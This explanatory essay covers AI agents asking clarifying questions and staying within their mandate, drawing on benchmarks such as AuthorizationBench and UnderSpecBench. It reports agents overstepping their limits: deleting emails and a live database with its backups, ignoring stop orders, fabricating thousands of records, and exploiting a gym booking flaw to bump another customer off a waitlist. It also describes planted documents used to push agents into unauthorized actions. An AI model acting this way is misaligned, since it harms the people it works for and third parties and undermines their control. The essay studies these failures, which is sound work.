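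If the agent knew which reading was right, it could always pick the action worth 10. That is 3.0 more than the expected value of acting without asking, so a question is worth at most 3.0. The agent should ask if interrupting her does harm equivalent to 1, but it should start answering tickets without asking if the harm is 4, perhaps because she is presenting to the board.

Many questions are worth less than that, because they settle less:

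| Question | Value of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which of the three do you mean? | 3.0 |
| Do you just want the count down? | 2.4 |
| Do you want every customer's problem solved? | 1.5 |
| Do you just want the tickets sorted? | 0.6 |
| What colour should the "urgent" label be? | 0 |

If the manager answers yes to the question about the count, which has a probability of 0.6, the agent can close tickets in bulk for a payoff of 10. If she answers no, A is three times as likely as C, and answering tickets is worth 8.5. The average payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 9.4, which is 2.4 more than acting without the answer. But if she is skimming her messages and answers wrongly one time in ten, that gain falls to about 1.2, mainly because a mistaken yes can lead to a mass closure she didn't want.

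Some agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, call such thresholds brittle because someone has to tune them for each task. A fixed threshold also leaves out the stakes. Suppose the agent becomes 90% sure of B and gives 8% to A and 2% to C. Its best action is now to close tickets in bulk, which is worth 7.3. A full answer would still add 2.7, almost as much as before, but an agent with an 80% threshold would close the tickets without asking.

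Dong and colleagues had agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the mental effort it required of the user. They tested this method on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when questions required a lot of effort.

### Who supplies the payoffs

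The rule needs numbers that nobody at the help desk has written down, but in experiments researchers supply them. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each decision into an optimization problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. An "operator" who knows the missing facts answers the agent's questions, and a judge scores the agent's plan against the true conditions. A good agent in this test asks only for the few facts that change its decision.

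The manager has no solver and no agreed value for the harm of angering a customer, so an agent working for her has to estimate the payoffs. Its estimates can determine whether it consults her. Suppose again that it is 90% sure of B and that an interruption lowers the payoff by 2. If it puts the payoff of a mass closure under A at −20, it asks first. If it puts that payoff at 0 because it sees no harm, an answer is worth only 1.1, so it closes the tickets without asking. Most of the −20 is harm to customers whose problems remain unsolved, and the manager might rate that harm lower than they would.

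The penalty for an interruption matters just as much. A developer who set it at 4 would have decided that the agent never asks the manager which reading she means. Pu and colleagues showed how easily a developer can change it. They added a short note about the user to the agent's standing instructions and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on incomplete tasks, 300 times with each version. The model asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, 186 when given no note, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive.

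Being able to ask questions raised the model's average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user, 16.7 with the executive and 23.3 with no note. The model asked the waiting user 80 more questions than it asked with no note, but gained only about two more points. The same simulated user answered in every version, so the model judged the value of the user's time entirely from the note. At the help desk, the IT department might write that note, and the manager might never see it.

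### When the goal or the limits are missing

Huang and colleagues tested how often agents ask, and what happens when they don't. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a directory, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each paired with four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and complied with the constraints, both as stated in the complete version. The figures are percentages of runs.

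| What the agent received | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

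When the instructions left out the goal, work usually stopped, which a principal would at least notice. Without the constraints, agents completed the task as often as with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule.

Agents asked about a missing goal far more often than about missing constraints. The experiment didn't test why, but the value of information may explain it. Asking is useful to an agent only if it thinks some answer would change what it does. Without a goal, an agent can't choose its next step, so it has an obvious reason to ask. Once it has a goal and a working tool, it can carry on, and it will see no value in asking about a ban if it assigns zero probability to one.

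The test materials probably strengthened this effect. In the scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open "validation packets", and the tool's description includes a warning that they expose credentials. The version with missing constraints omits both and tells the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. Few human assistants would have asked either. Huang and colleagues advise developers not to assume that a step is permitted because it is possible. This advice is as much about scope as about asking. They also suggest that people with little time to write should state the limits first, then the result they want, and then the background.

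The harness also made a large difference. On incomplete tasks, agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with another harness, OpenClaw. So an IT department that chooses a harness for its price may also affect how often the agent asks the manager a question.

Skill at following complete instructions didn't carry over to incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but the two lowest across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest rate on the incomplete versions, at 24.8%.

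Nobody answered the agents' questions. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask for the goal therefore usually counted as having failed, so the 12.5% success rate is partly a result of the design. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions:

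estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate with complete instructions. On this estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. The agent rarely asked about constraints, but those questions would probably have helped, since about 65% of the runs that contained one would have succeeded. The estimate is generous, because it assumes that every answer supplies everything missing and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

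Agents complied in 98.7% of runs with complete instructions, so the 0% doesn't show that they ignore limits they know about. When the constraints were missing, they broke rules that the request had left out. The benchmark's designers decided the true goal in this experiment, because they wrote the complete version and scored every run against it. A real manager might not mind if an agent opened a validation packet, or she might be furious. Either way, she can't tell from a finished task whether the agent kept to limits she forgot to mention.

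### Which gaps an agent can fill by itself

Many omissions do no harm, and asking about them wastes the principal's time. Pu and colleagues sorted omissions by experiment rather than by judging the wording. They had a model split each task's instructions into separate pieces of information, deleted one or two pieces, and ran agents on what was left. An omission was "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if the results varied and at least one attempt succeeded, and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. This produced 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks. The agents could question a simulated user, who knew what was missing and answered only about that.

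One of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, tests the use of many different software tools. Pu and colleagues selected tasks from it that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve in at least one of three attempts when the instructions were complete. After the deletions it solved 47% of them, or 78% when it could ask. What was missing mattered a great deal:

| Missing information | Solved without asking | Gain from being able to ask |
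|---|---|---|
| Goal | 42.3% | 30.8 points |
| Constraint | 36.7% | 40.8 points |
| Input, such as which file to use | 40.8% | 42.9 points |
| Context, such as which team "the team" means | 91.7% | 0 points |

Missing constraints seem far easier to repair in this study than in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, but the two teams use "constraint" differently. Huang and colleagues mean permissions and prohibitions. In this study, the word mostly refers to thresholds and methods, such as whether "top customers" are those who spend the most or those who order most often. An agent has to choose one to draw up the list, so it has a reason to notice the gap. But it can draw up the list without checking whether it may read customers' payment records.

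Vague wording can also do more harm than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong guess, but they sometimes noticed the gap when the detail was deleted. "Under control" is probably a similarly vague phrase. If the manager had written only "Support backlog, by Friday", the agent might have asked her a question.

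Models differed in how much they needed to ask. On a set of difficult coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and solved 79% with or without asking, perhaps because it found the missing details in the code. Gemini 3 Flash never asked and solved about 73%. These models have since been superseded, so the scores are out of date, but the number of questions a model asks would be a poor way to judge any model.

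### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to notice a gap in its instructions before it can decide whether to ask about it. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied this step separately in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Underspecificity in Software Engineering*. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real software faults. Agents then tried to fix each fault using the full report, the short one alone, or the short one with a simulated user who had the full report.

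Given only the short report and not told to ask questions, every model started work without asking any. When the instructions required questions, results improved by up to 74% over the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it achieved with full information, while Llama 3.1 reached 54%. But in a separate test of whether models could tell an incomplete report from a complete one, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well, with 89% and 84% accuracy.

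The simulated user was also more helpful than most real ones. It never got tired of questions, and it could tell the agent which files to change, something people who report faults often don't know. But not asking could be expensive. When details were missing, Claude Sonnet 4 explored so much that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the short reports to save money.

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, notice even less when information is missing. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first examined chat logs in which three junior researchers had rewritten their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first, usually the scope of the question, a technical term, or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds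 of information from questions in three benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. The table shows what the agents did when all three kinds were missing, with ranges across the benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
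| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

The quality of the answers, judged against the original question, fell by between 26% and 65%. In the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, there was no significant change in how well the sources supported the claims, so checking citations would not have revealed the problem. The agents had written sound reports on a different question rather than making things up. For example, when a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy lost its mention of surgery, the report shifted towards patients who were coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

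### Teaching models to ask

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to ask when it is unsure, but the model still has to recognise which cases are unclear. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that rewording the prompt helped only a little and that the effect varied by model.

Training could change the habit of guessing. Many models have probably learned to guess because the usual coding tests count only whether the program works. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) criticises the tests for this. To teach a model to ask instead, a developer needs tasks with something missing and a user, usually simulated, who can supply it. The developer can then reward the model for the final result and subtract a penalty for each question, to reflect the burden of interrupting the user. The model learns to ask about everything if the penalty is too low, and to guess if it is too high.

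The alternative is to train a model on examples of good behaviour. Wen and colleagues expect suitable examples to be scarce for long tasks, because each must contain a full course of research and well-judged questions along the way. They want the examples to teach the model to distinguish information it can find by searching further from information only the user can provide. An agent can look up the company's refund policy, but it can't look up a preference the manager has never expressed.

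A third option is to leave the model as it is and add the value-of-information calculation around it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system like this, and it beat a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It also did better than prompting, general reasoning and a method that picks whichever question reduces uncertainty most, and it asked fewer questions. A question can reduce uncertainty without improving a decision. If four label colours are equally likely, asking about the colour yields two bits of information, while asking whether the manager just wants the count down yields slightly less than one. The colour question is still worthless, because the answer doesn't change how the agent treats customers.

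This result favors calculation, but it doesn't show that training is the worse method in general, since a better-trained model might well have done better. Training a model to estimate payoffs more accurately would also improve the calculation.

Models also differ in how efficiently they ask. Li and colleagues created 2,250 tests by removing or blurring information in 750 programming problems, in three ways each. Eleven coding agents then questioned a scripted user. GPT-5-Coder needed an average of 1.49 turns of conversation to obtain a missing requirement, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.40. Yet when the agents could send only one message, the two were almost equally good at asking about the user's main intention, scoring 0.867 and 0.855. Spotting the right topic and getting a useful answer seem to be partly separate skills. The average number of turns covers only requirements that the agent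 eventually obtained, so an agent could score well by obtaining one easy requirement and missing the rest.

An agent can save turns by putting several questions in one message, but the user may not welcome this. A model that Pu and colleagues used as a judge flagged problems with the quality of the questions in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. Across all the models, the most common problem was combining several questions in one. The judge also flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of those GPT-5.2 runs. For the Gemini models, asking too little was the more common problem. A manager who receives six questions in one message may answer only the first, and the agent then has to interpret her silence on the rest.

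When an agent asks a question affects how useful the answer is and how much the question disrupts the person asked. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites studies of office work which found that the timing of an interruption affects results, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. If the agent asks about bulk closure on Monday morning, the answer can affect all 1,000 tickets, but once it has closed 800, the answer can affect only the other 200 unless someone can undo the closures. If she is in a meeting, the agent may still do better to wait an hour, provided it has harmless work to do in the meantime.

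### Asking compared with stating an assumption

Instead of interrupting the manager with a question, an agent can often tell her what it has assumed and carry on. It might write on Monday, "I'm taking this to mean that you want the customers' problems solved. Tell me if you only want the count lowered." In most conditions, the research agents did this far more often than they asked, and OpenAI's rules allow it in some cases. How well it replaces asking depends on whether she reads the message in time and can still reverse what the agent has done.

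Suppose the agent begins by answering tickets, and that redirecting it later wastes work worth 1. If the manager is certain to read the message in time, the result is worth 10 under A and 9 under B or C, or 9.3 on average. Asking a full question is worth only 9, because the interruption loses 1. If there is only an even chance that she reads the message in time, the average falls to 8.15 and asking is better. With these numbers, the assumption is better only if the chance that she reads it in time is above about 87%.

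If the agent assumes B and starts closing tickets, however, many customers will have received closure notices by the time the manager objects, and most of the harm may be done. Stating the assumption first makes the agent's conduct more honest but hardly improves the expected result. The agent could instead prepare a list of the tickets it proposes to close, state its assumption at the top, and work on something else until the manager replies. She could then correct the assumption before any customer heard from the agent.

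The research agents stated their assumptions without waiting for a reply. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question that Wen and colleagues tested, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing the gap. The researchers suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the worse gaps, which would have damaged the answer anyway. The comparison therefore suggests that an agent that has noticed a serious gap should often ask instead, though it doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. A reader who finds a wrong assumption in a finished report can correct it only by running the search again.

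Acting on a stated assumption can have an advantage over asking a question, because the manager may not know what she wants until she sees some results. A question that offers A, B and C may push her into choosing one before she has thought about it, and she might not realise that the agent left out a fourth possibility. If she sees 20 finished tickets, she can react to what the agent did. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system allows for this, since it can learn from corrections after it acts as well as from answers beforehand. Acting first works only if she looks at the results and the first mistakes do little harm.

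An agent that acts without asking or stating an assumption gives her the least opportunity to correct it. She would see the number of open tickets fall through the week, as she had hoped, and have no reason to suspect that the agent had chosen among three readings of her instruction, so she would probably find out from a customer.

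## Where the mandate ends

Suppose the agent does ask on Monday, and the manager replies that she means A, that she wants the customers' problems solved. On Tuesday the agent finds a customer who has waited two months for a replacement router, and it solves his problem by refunding him $400. This is the kind of outcome she wanted, but nobody had authorized the agent to spend the company's money. An agent's scope, the set of actions its principal has authorized for a task, can be much narrower than the set of actions that would achieve the goal.

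### Ability, authorization and harm

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent lists its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the threads were unimportant and the emails were promotions. The agent's access to her account let it delete emails, and the deletions did no harm, but her instruction authorized it only to suggest.

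Ability, authorization and harm can come in almost any combination. Imagine that the manager has asked the support agent only to suggest tickets to close:

| What the agent does | Does its login allow this? | Did she authorize it? | Does it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists 40 tickets it would close | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also closes one that is plainly spam | Yes | No | No |
| Also closes a report of an overheating battery | Yes | No | Yes |
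| Lists the battery report without comment, and she closes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to open an attachment it needs for the list | No | Yes | No |

Most safety tests for agents cover only the last column, so Emily's agent would pass them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the agent still wronged her, because exceeding an instruction weakens the principal's control and her trust in the agent, and because she may have to answer for what it did in her name.

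Good employees often go a little beyond their instructions and are thanked for it, and an agent that never did anything unasked would be tiresome to work with. Emily might have been glad to see the promotions gone. But she found out that the deletions were harmless only by going through the mailbox, which was much of the work she had hoped to hand over. If an agent sometimes deletes emails when she asks it to suggest deletions, she has to check every time. She can approve the deletions afterwards, as a company can ratify an unauthorized act, but by then she can no longer choose whether they happen.

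### A test of staying within scope

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure this separately from harm. Each task has an authorization contract with three parts:

𝒜 = (I, 𝒞, 𝒪)

An agent carrying out a principal's instruction completes the task if it meets at least one completion criterion, and it breaches its authorization if it takes at least one action outside it. It can do both in the same run. For example, one principal wanted help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum, but not post there from her account. The agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

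The researchers drew 44 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned these into tasks and wrote 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the kind of pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. The agents worked with simulated services in which they could take the unauthorized action but never had to. They could also question a simulated principal, who refused any step outside her authorization but didn't volunteer where the boundary was.

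Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Both used the same harness and high reasoning effort, so the difference comes from the model.

Across the 24 configurations, task completion was uncorrelated with breaches of the agent's limits. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks, roughly the same share as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but it had the three highest rates of completing a task while breaching its limits. Some agents breached their limits and still failed to finish. Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace, searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps.

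More reasoning effort hardly changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Individual configurations moved by up to about six percentage points in either direction, but none of those changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This isn't very surprising, because an agent can reason its way to a better plan but not to permission it hasn't been given. If it has read nothing about whether it is allowed to send an email in someone's name, thinking for longer won't settle the question and may even lead it to justify sending the email anyway.

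Zhang and colleagues conclude from a violation rate of 19.2% that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. That seems too strong, because they built every task around a known temptation, usually one that had already led an agent to overstep, and most everyday errands contain none. However, they counted only the actions listed in each contract, so an agent could overstep in an unlisted way and still pass. The 19.2% is more useful for comparing agents and conditions than for predicting how often agents will overstep in an office.

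The boundary was sometimes open to interpretation. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them disagreed with its verdict on three. In one of these, a performer had asked the AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues, cities, ticket tier and a short memo. The person thought the extra details exceeded the instruction. The model classed them as harmless context, since the contract prohibited only sending the full records, with their guest lists and access codes.

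### Ordinary pressure

In the 44 cases, Zhang and colleagues also identified 14 kinds of pressure that tend to push agents past their limits. Only two involve an attacker. The table describes five of the others, with invented examples from the help desk.

| Pressure on the agent | At the help desk |
|---|---|
| The permitted route takes more steps than a shortcut | Getting a missing detail from a customer takes a day, and closing the ticket takes a second |
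| Something urgent or tempting lies just outside the task | While answering a ticket, the agent sees an unpaid invoice and starts chasing it |
| Someone without authority says the step is reasonable | A customer writes that support "always" waives the fee |
| An expired instruction still seems to apply | In December the manager allowed closures without a reply, for the holiday rush only |
| The goal and the limits conflict, and nobody has ranked them | She wants every customer answered by Friday and every answer checked by a colleague who is away |

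In 87 pairs of tasks, the researchers kept the setting and stakes the same and compared an ordinary pressure with a malicious one, such as a planted document ordering the agent to do something unauthorized. Agents breached their limits in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure, and the rate was higher under ordinary pressure for all four models. A likely reason is that developers have trained models to distrust orders planted in documents, while a shortcut or an impatient customer looks like a normal part of the task.

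Another 91 pairs varied only whether the unauthorized action would do direct harm. The breach rate was 17.9% when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash had a clearly lower breach rate when the action would do direct harm. A test that looked only for harm would have missed the 36.6% of all breaches that occurred in tasks without direct harm.

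Agents that consulted the principal before finishing breached their limits in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. It doesn't show that asking prevents breaches, because an agent that asks may already have noticed the limit and might have respected it anyway. An agent can also ask about one step and then overstep on another. The simulated principal read every request before approving it, which a busy person might not do.

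### Limits that nobody wrote down

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user doesn't state any limits because she assumes they are obvious. It calls an action overeager if the request doesn't authorize it, even implicitly, and the action changes something or reads something sensitive. In one scenario, a user casually asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old file holding the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

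The researchers first wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models:

| Model | Overeager runs with the paragraph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Agents mostly stayed within limits that were written down, and overstepped much more often when they had to infer them. Agents in the AM-Bench experiment behaved similarly when their instructions left out the constraints. The result also complicates the design of such tests, because a prompt that spells out the limits tests whether an agent can follow them rather than whether it can tell where its authority ends.

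The paragraph's general effect is less certain. When Qu and colleagues also randomly varied the phrasing, the files and the number of distractions, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. They think the first set of scenarios was unusually sensitive to the wording.

The main experiment used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. The harness mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks the user whether to continue. Asking didn't seem to reduce the amount of work done. OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks than the other harnesses, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. The experiment used fixed rules to identify overeager runs. When people rechecked 50 runs, they found no missed cases but some false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

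AuthorizationBench also included OpenHands, but the choice of harness hardly mattered, with average rates between 18.1% and 19.7% across all three. Zhang and colleagues gave agents in every harness a way to reach the principal, which may have removed the advantage OpenHands had in the other study. If so, users in that study were probably protected because OpenHands agents tended to stop and ask, which other harnesses could copy.

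A follow-up study, *SNARE* (2026), ran 10,000 tests on four coding agents with five models each and found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of them. In one scenario, the user asked only for help moving an old database to a new format, and all four agents shown exposed the live system's passwords. The overall rate is almost the same as in AuthorizationBench, probably by coincidence. *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to draw out overeager behaviour, so its rate, like AuthorizationBench's, doesn't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary work.

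A user may also fail to say which object she means. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, where a mistake can delete a company's data. It cites an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task meant only for the staging environment, a copy used for testing. The instruction didn't enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it.

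UnderSpecBench contains 69 kinds of task, such as deleting an old branch of code or silencing an alert. Each has 32 versions of the instruction, with the system and the correct action kept fixed. The versions vary in how clearly the user states the action (four levels), how precisely she identifies its target (four levels), and whether the work touches a contained system or a shared one (two levels). Five combinations of harness and model attempted all 2,208 instructions with every confirmation step switched off. The figures are percentages of all runs.

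| Harness and model | Did the right thing and no more | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

An agent overstepped if it acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required. Of the runs in which agents acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% involved at least one such error. DeepSeek-v4 did best on correct actions but also overstepped most, because it almost never stopped to ask.

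How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%. Agents looked around, picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. They should not have chosen at all, because nobody could have chosen reliably from such an instruction. Agents recovered better from vague wording about the action, provided the target was clear.

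The potential for damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction said the system was contained and 64.0% when it said the system was shared. This is a fairly weak test because only the wording signalled the difference. Still, the result fits the pattern of when agents asked questions. They asked more often as the target became less clear, but questions didn't increase steadily as the intention became less clear. Ji and colleagues think an agent asks when it can see that a specific fact is missing, such as which of four branches the user meant. Danger doesn't create that kind of gap, so the agent has nothing obvious to ask.

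Agents exceeded the necessary scope more often when they worked through shared controls, where a mistake can spread further. On tasks that change one bounded object, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the kind of work. On the two kinds that run through shared controls, such as traffic routing and alerting, the rates were 59.8% and 77.2%. At the help desk, an agent that wrongly closes a ticket affects one customer, but one that edits the rule for closing silent tickets affects everyone who writes in. The models in this study are mostly small and have since been replaced by newer ones, so the rates may not last. The advice that follows from them still takes little effort to apply. If the manager can spell out only one detail, she should say exactly which tickets she means.

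### How a limit gets lost

A principal can state a limit clearly, and the agent can understand it and still break it later. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave her email access to an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI agents. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't take action until I tell you to". *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay that draws on press reports, recounts that the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue ordered it to stop several times from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process by hand.

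Huang attributes this to the agent's memory system, which dropped the instruction. If so, Yue's words were clear and the agent didn't misread them. The limit failed because it existed only as a sentence in the agent's memory. Account permissions that let the agent read but not delete would have enforced the limit even after the agent lost the instruction.

A week's work on 1,000 tickets won't fit in a model's context window, so the harness periodically compresses older material, often by replacing it with a summary. A summary naturally keeps the goal, since the rest of the work refers to it, but may drop a prohibition that hasn't come up yet because it looks like an unimportant detail. If each compression had a 95% chance of preserving any given limit, a single limit would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten compressions, and five independent limits would have only an 8% chance of all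 surviving. The 95% figure is invented, but the example shows how an agent can end the week with the right goal while missing some of its original limits.

Limits can also disappear when no text has been lost. AuthorizationBench includes cases in which the agent loses track of an early detail among a large amount of ordinary material, even though it could have reread it, and others in which the agent relies on outdated information from an earlier session. But its runs last five minutes and at most 35 steps, so they can't show how often limits disappear over several days. The evidence for that comes mostly from incidents.

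Emphasizing an instruction doesn't seem to help much either. Huang also describes an investor who spent days building a product with a coding agent from Replit and wrote his key constraints in capital letters. The agent worked well enough for eight days, but on the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of company executives, then created 4,000 fake ones.

An agent can also lose a limit when it hands work to other agents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, OpenClaw agents can create sub-agents for specialized tasks. A sub-agent usually works from the instruction its parent wrote, which can be as incomplete as a person's. The manager might say on Monday that customers with contracts must always get a reply. On Wednesday the support agent, short of time, might tell a sub-agent to "close everything that has been silent for a month". The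 sub-agent would follow that instruction exactly, and the contract customers would get no reply, even though neither agent had decided to break the manager's rule.

Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal for such hand-offs, in which an agent passing on part of its plan would attach a "delegation capability token". The token would state what the next agent is allowed to do, based on the parent task rather than inferred from the wording of the request. The restriction about contract customers would then reach the next agent even if the support agent didn't mention it. Somebody would still have to put that restriction into the first token, which could contain only the limits the manager had thought of.

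### When a workaround becomes a new task

An agent can also end up doing work nobody asked for while still pursuing the original goal. Suppose it can't merge two help desk tickets because they belong to different customer accounts, although the same man holds both accounts. The agent decides to merge the accounts first. This is a sensible way to reduce the backlog, but the agent is now editing customer records, and nobody has considered whether it should be allowed to do that.

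Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues that such workarounds need a different control from cases in which an agent fails to identify its scope in the first place. She proposes that whenever a task changes materially, the surrounding system should decide whether to authorize the next action, not the agent that is trying to finish. The system is better placed to decide, but it needs a way to tell a material change from the dozens of small changes that every task contains. Whoever writes the rule for what counts as material is again deciding how far the mandate extends.

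The Indian Express reports that a man in Australia asked an OpenClaw agent to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It reported that it had removed the person in first place as a test, which moved him up to third. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) adds that neither Anthropic, whose model the agent used, nor the maker of the booking software had responded to requests for comment, so the story rests mainly on the man's account.

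His wording was loose but not unusual. He asked what was possible, and a human assistant would probably have said that booking the class wasn't, or at least not fairly. The agent wrongly took a question about ability as permission to act, and a request to book a class had turned into a test of the gym's software. The limits failed too, because the booking system allowed the change. Engadget asks whether he was supposed to tell the agent not to hack anything or remove anyone from a list. Under the approach agency law takes to human agents, he wasn't, because any reasonable reading of an instruction includes some implied limits.

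Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) treats the case as a real example of the AI genie, which its author had used in talks as a hypothetical. The comparison fits only in part, because King Midas got something he didn't want, while this man did want to move up the list. The problem was the means. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, noted that he hadn't explicitly approved the removal, but his approval wouldn't have been enough, because the place on the list belonged to somebody else. A principal can't authorize an agent to do what she has no right to do herself. For example, the manager can let the agent close her company's tickets, but not read a customer's private email to find out what he wants.

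A month later the Australian government reported a more serious incident. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website earlier in the year. If that description is right, a limit failed. We can't tell from "infiltrated" what the agent had been asked to do, so we don't know whether the words or the inference failed as well.

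An agent can exceed its mandate through many small steps, even when no single step looks like a new task. Huang points out that users give permission for a whole task, software checks that permission one operation at a time, and the damage appears in the outcome. An agent that closes 800 tickets from silent customers is making a decision about how the company treats its customers, but software that checks each closure separately would not detect this, because closing one such ticket is routine.

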